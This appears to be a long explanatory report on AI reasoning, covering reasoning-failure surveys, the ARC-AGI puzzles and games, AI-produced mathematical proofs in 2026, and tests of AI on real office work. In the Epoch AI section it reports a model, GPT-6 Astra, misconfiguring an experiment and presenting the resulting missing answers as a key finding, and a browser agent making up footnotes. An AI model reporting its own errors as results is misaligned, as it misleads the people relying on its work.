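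### Three types of failure

Mathematics questions and puzzles cover only some of the ways in which models reason badly. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, surveyed the wider research and divided the failures into three types:

- Fundamental failures come from the way models are built and trained, and affect many kinds of task. For example, outdated information confuses models much more than it confuses people. A model that reads ten successive blood pressure readings may give an old one when asked for the latest.
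- Domain-specific failures affect a particular area. One is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. A typical test describes a closed box with the wrong label and asks what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. GPT-4 struggled with tests of this kind that young children find easy.
- Failures of robustness occur when a small change alters the result. Models have given contradictory moral judgments after someone slightly reworded the question.

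One weakness can belong to more than one type. For example, some models pass the usual theory-of-mind tests but fail when the wording changes.

The survey appeared in February 2026, but much of its evidence is older. On theory of mind, it names GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-mini, all released before 2025. GPT-3 failed most of the tests, while the later GPT-4o and o1-mini passed many standard ones but remained sensitive to changes in them.

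The word "fundamental" therefore calls for some caution, because it implies that a failure will persist unless developers change something basic about how they build or train models. Song and colleagues discuss possible causes, including the way models spread their attention over complex tasks and the goal of predicting the next token. But most tests record only a model's answers, and wrong answers from one generation of models can't show that the next will make the same mistakes. People also make some of the same mistakes. For example, the order in which they receive information affects their judgment, but this isn't usually taken to mean that they cannot reason.

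*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, June 2026) similarly describes the reasoning of language models as fragile and sensitive to the wording of prompts. It covers more than 300 papers, but its yearly counts stop at 2025.

### What newer tests find

Studies from 2026 suggest that models are still sensitive to how a problem is presented. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested several reasoning models on lists of simple conditions, such as "Ann or Bob must come" and "Bob or Carol must stay at home". The models had to determine whether all the conditions could hold at once. Reordering the conditions, renaming the variables or adding irrelevant material changed their accuracy sharply, even when the problem stayed the same size. Models also sometimes correctly identified that a solution existed but gave an answer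 that broke a condition.

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (September 2026) tested eight newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, on scientific tasks spread over several exchanges. Altering the data or statistical evidence lowered their accuracy by 34 to 53 percentage points. Models that did better on the unaltered tasks sometimes lost more. Altered evidence is a harder test than a new name in a school question, and scientists would probably lose some accuracy too, but the drops are large for models that otherwise do well.

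Since Apple's studies, the better models have improved enough that rewording a school question no longer lowers their accuracy much, and they have little trouble with a river-crossing puzzle involving three pairs. With suitable software, language models can also complete very long sequences of moves. In more recent tests, models still have trouble with impossible premises and altered evidence, so it is risky to rely on a model's answer when nobody has checked the information it was given.

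## Learning unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI tests

The Tower of Hanoi and school word problems appear all over the web, so a model's training data may include a lot about them. The ARC-AGI tests instead use puzzles and games designed to be unfamiliar to every test taker. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the first of these tests, wanted to measure how well a system learns something new.

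Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and distinguishes it from skill at a task. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence. If one person plays an unfamiliar card game well after ten hands and another needs ten thousand, they end up equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. A fair comparison also has to account for what each already knew, because someone who has played similar games has less to learn.

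### Puzzles with coloured grids

Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 with the paper. In one of the test's public puzzles, each example shows a grid of green lines on a black background before and after a change. Any black area completely enclosed by the lines turns yellow, and everything else stays the same. After a few examples, the solver gets a new grid and must produce the changed version with every cell right.

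Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering one answer doesn't help with the next. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside versus outside. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle.

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, so it had already seen the format. But the test puzzles were private and had their own rules, so o3 could not simply repeat answers from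 its training.

More pretraining doesn't seem to have been enough for models to do well on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize writes in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper that models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on the test in March 2026. The breakthrough came from scaling up reasoning.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but often combines several rules in one puzzle, and people take about five minutes to solve one. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the results that the foundation announced on 4 December 2026, four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

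The winning programs had to run without internet access, so they could not use the leading commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an open model. Several copies of the model each write a program that turns the "before" grids into the "after" grids and test it on the examples. Another copy then inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

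Some of this success may be the kind of skill that Chollet says developers can produce with enough training data. A developer can ask a model to invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. With enough invented puzzles, most private ones will resemble at least one of them. ARC Prize believes that this has happened, by accident or design. Its evidence includes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers and correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC-AGI or its colour code.

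Networks that start with no pretraining are a better test of learning from little data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles alone. It scored 44% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that ARC-AGI-1 is still unsolved as a measure of data efficiency. This is a fair point under Chollet's definition, which takes experience into account, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know what a fully trained system can learn next.

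### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple video games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the aim as well as the rules.

In the game cd82, for example, the screen shows a container, some paint and a small target picture in the top left corner. One key turns the container and another dips it in the paint. The player has to work out that the aim is to copy the target. Copying it takes several turns and dips in the right order. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

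To tell whether a game was new, the designers also compared a single program that solves two games with two separate programs that solve one each. They considered the games too similar if the single program was less than half as long as the other two combined. They also made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them largely different rules. These measures partly answer the earlier objection that critics should define an unfamiliar case before they see whether a network fails on it.

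The score for each level compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the people who completed that level:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

1. If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 100%. A model that takes 40 scores (20/40)² = 25%.
2. The program stops a model that reaches five times the baseline, here 100 actions. A model that beats the baseline can earn at most 115% for a level, so one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result.
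3. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game such as cd82, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which add up to 21. A model that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29%.
4. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average over all games.

Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves.

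A typical person scores well below 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two people on a panel of around ten finished each one. Among the public games, eight of eleven people finished cd82, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. Across all the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on those games.

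### How the leading models' scores rose

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.50%. If each of the 55 private games in the test set had six levels, a model could score about that much by completing only the first level of six games at the human pace. The table shows how quickly this changed. The "Provider Adapter" is a harness that uses memory features supplied by the model's developer, and a dash means no score with it is given here.

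| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

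In May, ARC Prize staff examined 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 playing the public games. They used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identifies three common problems.

In the most frequent failure, a model noticed what an action did but could not work out how it fit into the game as a whole. In cd82, Opus knew by the fourth step that one key turned the container, and by the sixth it had seen another key apply the paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target.

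Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about falling sand or flooding areas with colour, and another game as Breakout, so it wasted actions on the wrong rules.

Finally, a model could complete a level with a wrong explanation of why its actions worked. In a game called ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions under the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, and Opus never recovered from the mistake.

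When they failed, Opus tended to settle on a theory too early and act on it, whereas GPT-5.5 tended to consider many theories, sometimes including the right one, without committing to any. These are failures of learning, and they fit the critics' account of networks that recognise a resemblance but miss the rule, although part of the cause lay outside the models.

### What the harness left out

ARC-AGI-3's standard harness kept the visible reply that a model gave with each move but discarded its private reasoning. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A model playing cd82 was therefore much like a person who keeps a notebook but forgets all their thoughts after every move. Such a person could read which moves they had made but would have to work out again why they had made them.

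In July OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its harness kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and, when the record grew too long, replaced older material with a summary (called compaction). On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. These scores are not comparable to the 7.8% in the table, which comes from the harder private games. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness.

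In September, ARC Prize tested Astra with both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% used different harnesses for the two models. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness.

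The comparison was misleading, but the headline exaggerates in the other direction, because both the model and the harness clearly matter. OpenAI's similar harness had raised Sol's score to only 38.3%, and that was on easier games. The table also shows the best score in the standard harness rising from 0.50% to 81.2% in nine months.

In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with its private reasoning turned off but 17.5% with low reasoning effort. This odd result fits OpenAI's explanation, because without private reasoning the model may do more of its reasoning in its visible reply, which that harness keeps.

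ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things. The standard score compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, in which each model has to decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model plays with the memory its developer designed for it. The second score seems more relevant to whether neural networks can learn unfamiliar tasks, because the human players also kept their train of thought from one move to the next.

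When a harness includes strategies for these particular games, some of the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote it. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. They got their best score by running one model first, using a stronger model to rerun the games where the first scored below 80, and keeping the higher score for each game. Scores on public games are weak evidence, since ARC Prize has released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human games.

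Developers can also move functions from the harness into the model. Outside researchers first prompted GPT-3 to write out its steps, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do this. If developers build better memory into the models, the gap between the two scores should shrink.

### How Astra played

Astra avoided the problems of the May models partly by keeping much better notes. In the standard harness, it invented a shorthand for each game. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists in order the changes it had to make to two coloured mechanisms. Other notes recorded the position of each control, the direction the player was facing and whether the player was carrying anything. The shorthand is fairly close to the symbol manipulation Marcus recommends, although nobody built it into the model.

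In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so this test is better evidence of what the model and its software can do together than of how Astra compares with people.

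With the Provider Adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had not expected this before the launch. It thought people would remain more efficient than AI, because even a successful model might need far more exploration.

Astra used actions efficiently, but it was expensive to run. The run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The score leaves out this cost, and it also leaves out what a player learned before the game began, whether from Astra's training data or a person's years of experience. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures only part of what Chollet means by intelligence, which is how much a player has to try in a new setting before it can act well there.

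Smaller systems have made progress too. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56%, though no team took the $700,000 grand prize. Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, tests ideas about the rules with short runs of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. Playing the test games does not change its weights, so everything it learns during a game is held in its notes and the text it is currently working with.

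### How much the result counts for

In April 2026, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper said that AI reasoning seemed tied to what a model already knew, and that even the latest reasoning models had only a limited ability to handle new domains. Five months later, Astra worked out unfamiliar rules and goals in fewer actions than most of the people who had finished the same levels. This is strong evidence against the claim that neural networks can only repeat patterns from their training, because the result would be very surprising if they couldn't learn new rules. The first-step fallacy doesn't explain it away.

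One reason for caution is that developers can train models on thousands of their own games in the same format, even if ARC Prize keeps its games secret. Some of Astra's ability could therefore come from this kind of training, as with the coloured grids. The private games would still have required it to discover new rules, but it would have had more practice at this than the human players.

The games are also much simpler than most of life. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, each level has a definite end, and the game shows when the player has won. A new employee has to deal with colleagues who change their minds, goals that conflict and mistakes that may not show up for months. For similar reasons, ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization, but not AGI. The test also doesn't measure lasting learning, since a model can master a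 game through its notes without retaining the skill afterwards.

### Replacing a test once models pass it

ARC Prize has responded to each success with a harder test. It announced ARC-AGI-2 in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the article that reported o3's scores. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

This can be a sound method. No set of puzzles can cover every skill a person could learn, so passing one can't prove that a system meets ARC Prize's definition of AGI. The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, and it has not changed its definition. Some of its rule changes have helped the models. In April it replaced the second-best human player with the median as its baseline, which raised scores slightly, and in September it began publishing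 results for models that use their developers' own memory features.

The complaint about moving goalposts is partly fair, though. Designers who keep looking for tasks that current models fail will usually find some, so a low score on a new test partly reflects how they chose the tasks. ARC Prize also treated scores below 1% as strong evidence against AGI. When it released its human results in April, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." By the same reasoning, scores near 100% must count at least somewhat in favour of AGI.

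A series of tests also needs a stopping point. Chollet gave one in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The trend is towards that point. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for AI for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for less than two and ARC-AGI-3 for about six months.

The tests have also become harder for people. An early puzzle took 30 seconds, while a successful attempt at a game took about eight minutes, and most attempts at the public games failed. ARC-AGI-4 will show a real gap between people and the leading models if ordinary people can readily do its tasks and the models can't. If most people can't invent the required ideas either, the test will measure something other than the general intelligence Chollet set out to test.

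## Whether ability in mathematics carries over to ordinary work

ARC Prize's designers have to work to keep their games unlike anything in a model's training data. Open mathematical problems are unfamiliar in a stronger sense, because nobody has written down an answer for a model to learn. In 2026 language models solved many of them, including some that mathematicians had worked on for generations. These results are the strongest evidence against the claim that neural networks reason poorly, but they don't settle whether a system that can solve such problems can also do the rest of what people do.

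### The open problems AI solved in 2026

The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's centre line.

In August an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic (2026) says that Claude doubted the result at first and reached it after "some encouraging prompts", and that two of the company's mathematicians validated the paper. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes one that rules out zeros in the outer eighth of the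 strip on each side, where mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a narrow sliver. A proof of the hypothesis itself followed on 20 November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits it to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, working with internal Claude models.

Three days later Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, explains that the problem dates from the late 1970s and that researchers saw it as preparation for the best-known open question in computer science. That question is whether an answer that can be checked quickly can always be found quickly.

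djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved in total from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Mentions measure how much attention a problem gets, not how deep it is, but the count makes it harder to argue that AI had solved only problems nobody cared about.

Scores on set questions rose just as fast. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, at about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering. Epoch AI had revised the tier in between, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the revision can't plausibly explain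 so large a rise.

### A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI's October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. A unique game is a colouring puzzle. Suppose there are ten colours and many dots, some joined by lines. Each line has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. For example, a rule might require the right dot to be blue if the left dot is red.

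If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find:

1. Choose a colour for one dot.
2. The rules then fix the colours of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, and so on.
3. If two rules clash, start again with a different colour for the first dot. With ten colours, this takes at most ten attempts.

The method breaks down when even a few rules conflict with the rest, because one bad rule can make every colour that follows from it wrong. A seemingly easier task is to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from one in which at most 1% can. Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, this is at least as hard as a large family of well-known problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

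Researchers prove results like this by translating a problem already known to be hard into a colouring puzzle. If the original problem has a solution, it must be possible to satisfy nearly all the puzzle's rules at once, and if it has none, hardly any. The translation usually relies on a code that writes each possible answer as a long, redundant string, so that checking a few places will probably expose a wrong one. The hard part is finding a code that works with rules this simple.

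In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions sent to him by his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She said that the proof uses a completely new code with a strange recursive construction, and she called the code "some alien craziness". It differs from the two earlier codes she named, and she still suspected that a third, more natural code might also lead to a proof.

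So the proof needed both a new idea and a long argument built on it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that networks only match patterns, unless "pattern matching" is defined broadly enough to include most of what mathematicians do.

People had a small part in finding the proof. Khot had stated the problem, OpenAI put it to the model, and the model produced the argument. The proof comes with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones. An advisory group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten recommended that OpenAI release the results. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by anyone. Moshkovitz could not read this one without AI help and asked Astra to assemble the main claims from different parts of the paper.

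Outsiders know much less about how the model arrived at its ideas. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

### Whether mathematics is a special case

Critics can accept all this and still argue, based on the types of results AI has produced, that mathematics suits these models unusually well. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (August 2026) divides AI's mathematical advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

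The best-known counterexample is the one Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found in July to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The conjecture concerns rules that move points around using polynomials, such as the rule that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches space at each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere, and the rule that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes the first. The conjecture says that whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial rule undoes the original. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the counterexample, a rule in three dimensions, took 216 characters to write down. One can check it by confirming that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that the rule sends two different points to the same place. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and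 very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the result had been verified by the next morning.

Most of the later results were not counterexamples. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. djbinder found that counterexamples were a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems and a quarter of human results over the past decade. The two counts probably overlap, but neither suggests that AI relies on counterexamples more than people do.

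The other half of the essay's description has held up better. The October paper on the zeta function presents its contribution as making two existing methods work together. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports that OpenAI's solutions to two problems use one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from another field. He says the two problems could hardly be further apart. But Sauer also repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply repeatedly. Seeing that an old trick fits a new problem is a large part of mathematical reasoning, so the reuse of known methods is a weak reason to discount the results. The description also doesn't fit the new code in the Unique Games proof.

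A better reply is that attempts are cheap and a machine can discard the failures. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported results on roughly 9% of them. The company says that 63% of those results are full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems, and that many of the rest cover special cases. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of a typical result at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each reported result cost between about $1,000 and $11,000, still far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

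A success rate of 9% is excellent in mathematics but would be useless in many jobs. If a company asked a model for 4,000 marketing plans and 372 were superb, someone spending an hour on each plan would need about two years to read them all, and might still pick the wrong ones. Lean does the equivalent work for formal proofs by checking them automatically.

Automatic checking has limits even in mathematics. Only 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean certificate, and even for those, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Some problems can be checked without Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page lists open problems chosen so that a purpose-built program can test any proposed answer. One is to find a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in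 exactly half their places. A program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments, but being able to check a grid is little help in finding one.

Because proofs are easy to check, developers could train models to find them by rewarding right answers, and can trust the output. Easy checking doesn't explain how the models find proofs, though. If each step of a 100-step proof offered only ten choices, there would be 10^100 possible proofs, far too many to try, so a model that succeeds after a few hours must be choosing its steps well. Easy checking is therefore a better reason to doubt that the ability will carry over to ordinary work than to doubt that the models reason.

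Signs of this limit appear within mathematics itself. Lean does not check for clarity, and experts keep complaining about the writing. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper "horribly written". In August Alpöge announced a proof that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that complex numbers can serve as coordinates on it. The paper is nearly 100 pages long and was written using Claude, and the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, quoted in Quanta Magazine, called it poorly written too. The models are worse at explaining an argument than at finding one, though explaining an argument to a colleague is much closer to ordinary work.

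### Why ordinary work is harder to grade

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects that clients had already paid people to do. In the first results, from October 2025, Scale AI reported that the best agent completed 2.5% of 240 projects acceptably. Those projects accounted for $1,720 of the $143,991 paid to the human freelancers. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer systems do considerably better, though people still grade the work.

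An AI judge has the same weaknesses as the AI it is judging. In one case, exposing a fake 3D rendering by GPT-5.5 meant opening the project file and inspecting the shapes. A judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do that. The center also cites OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which an automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

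Epoch AI also grades by hand, with the advantage of knowing exactly what it expects of the work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt per task, with no human help.

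The score is the share of Epoch AI's requirements for an employee's work that the model's work met. At 100%, Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements.

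In two of the failures, the models missed their own mistakes, which most colleagues would have noticed but no program would have flagged. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart with far too much on it, while a human designer given the same task drew a clean, simple one.

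Epoch AI had also dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the average score down, so the average will understate progress if Epoch AI keeps removing them.

### The November results

In November Epoch AI reported a new round of tests on six models, including the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard for employees on any task. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. Two Claude models did meet the standard for contractors in analysing a data centre, which is lower, but Epoch AI presumably pays people to meet it.

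In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempts and miss the most important findings. Such systems also settle famous open problems, but in mathematics someone else has usually decided what is worth proving, and a failed first attempt can be recognised because the proof doesn't work. A researcher with a spreadsheet has to decide which of 20 true statements matters, and has no similar check to reveal a bad choice.

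The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This makes the other faults hard to fix by asking a model to criticise and redo its work, since the model may not detect them.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, noticed something similar in the same month. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The result covered 35 major works, annotated the poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere, and contained no major errors that Mollick could find. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", the second was a children's game about ringing bells, and Fable explained the rhythm of some poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable did not identify any of these problems itself, though each took only minutes to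 fix once Mollick had pointed it out.

Mollick calls the model almost an AGI, using a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. He chose the tasks himself and judged most of them informally, so his account is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's. Still, he reports that errors and hallucinations are no longer the main problem, which fits Epoch AI's examples, where most of the facts were right but the judgment was poor.

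### How two models can tie on an index and differ at work

The 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is surprising because the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index assumes that each model has a single ability *C* and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*. It then predicts each score as

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

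and picks the values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This allows Epoch AI to compare models that took different tests.

But a single number for each model can hide large differences between its abilities. Suppose there are only two benchmarks, one for mathematics and one for software, both with difficulty 160 and steepness 0.1. One model has an ability of 170 in mathematics and 150 in software, so it scores 73% and 27%. Another has an ability of 160 in both, so it scores 50% on each. The index gives both models 160, but the second will do much better at a job that consists entirely of writing software.

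The real models differ in a similar way, though less sharply. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the September version of Astra scored 170 on a mathematics-only index and 164 on a software index, on which Fable 5.1 scored 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra was also poor at software engineering. Epoch AI's tasks include building interactive data tools but not proving theorems, so they probably suit Fable better.

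This doesn't prove that Fable is better at professional work in general. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design. Chance could also account for part of the gap. If a model's score on one task typically varies by 20 points between attempts, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 8.5. Two equally good models would then differ by at least 17 points about one time in 20.

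The October results are another reason not to read much into small differences on the index. GPT-6 Astra was then three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two did equally well on Epoch AI's tasks.

### What it means for scores to rise together

Benchmark scores are correlated if a model that beats another on one test usually beats it on others too. Statisticians summarise this with a common factor, a single number for each model that predicts as much of the variation in all the scores as possible. If ten equally weighted benchmarks each had a correlation of *r* with every other, the factor would explain (1 + 9*r*)/10 of the variation, which ranges from 10% with no correlation to 100% with perfect correlation.

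The share depends heavily on which models one compares. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general ability and a benchmark-specific effect, and that these effects have a standard deviation of 4 points.

- Across several generations of models, general ability might have a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation between benchmarks is then 10² / (10² + 4²) ≈ 0.86, and the factor explains about 88% of the variation.
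- Among the leading models of one month, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 2 points. The correlation falls to 2² / (2² + 4²) = 0.2, and the factor explains 28%.

These figures are invented, but they show how both sides can be right. Defenders of incremental progress compare generations of models and see nearly every ability improve together. Mitchell says that an AI system's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at another, and that argument is stronger for models of similar overall ability, such as Fable and Astra.

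A strong common factor is some evidence for the continuum that Mitchell questioned, because such a factor would be less likely if every ability needed its own breakthrough. It doesn't show that making a model better at mathematics makes it better at anything else, because developers train their models in many fields at once. To test that, they would have to train a model further on mathematics alone.

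The correlations also come from systems that were already fairly general. AlphaGo and AlexNet could not have taken most of the tests, so the common factor is little help in judging whether a narrow program can become general by small steps. The factor also reflects only abilities that somebody has tested. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that most benchmarks favour clean, self-contained tasks because testers want to grade them quickly and automatically. A model could improve steadily on every such test and still fall short on work that can't be graded that way.

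### Everyday tasks where AI still trails people

The same article, from February 2026, describes AI attempts to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a chore that usually takes a member of Epoch AI's staff about two hours. Claude, working through a web browser, could not reliably copy and paste the text. ChatGPT's browser agent managed the main text but made up the footnotes. The author thought there was an even chance that AI could do the whole job by mid-2028.

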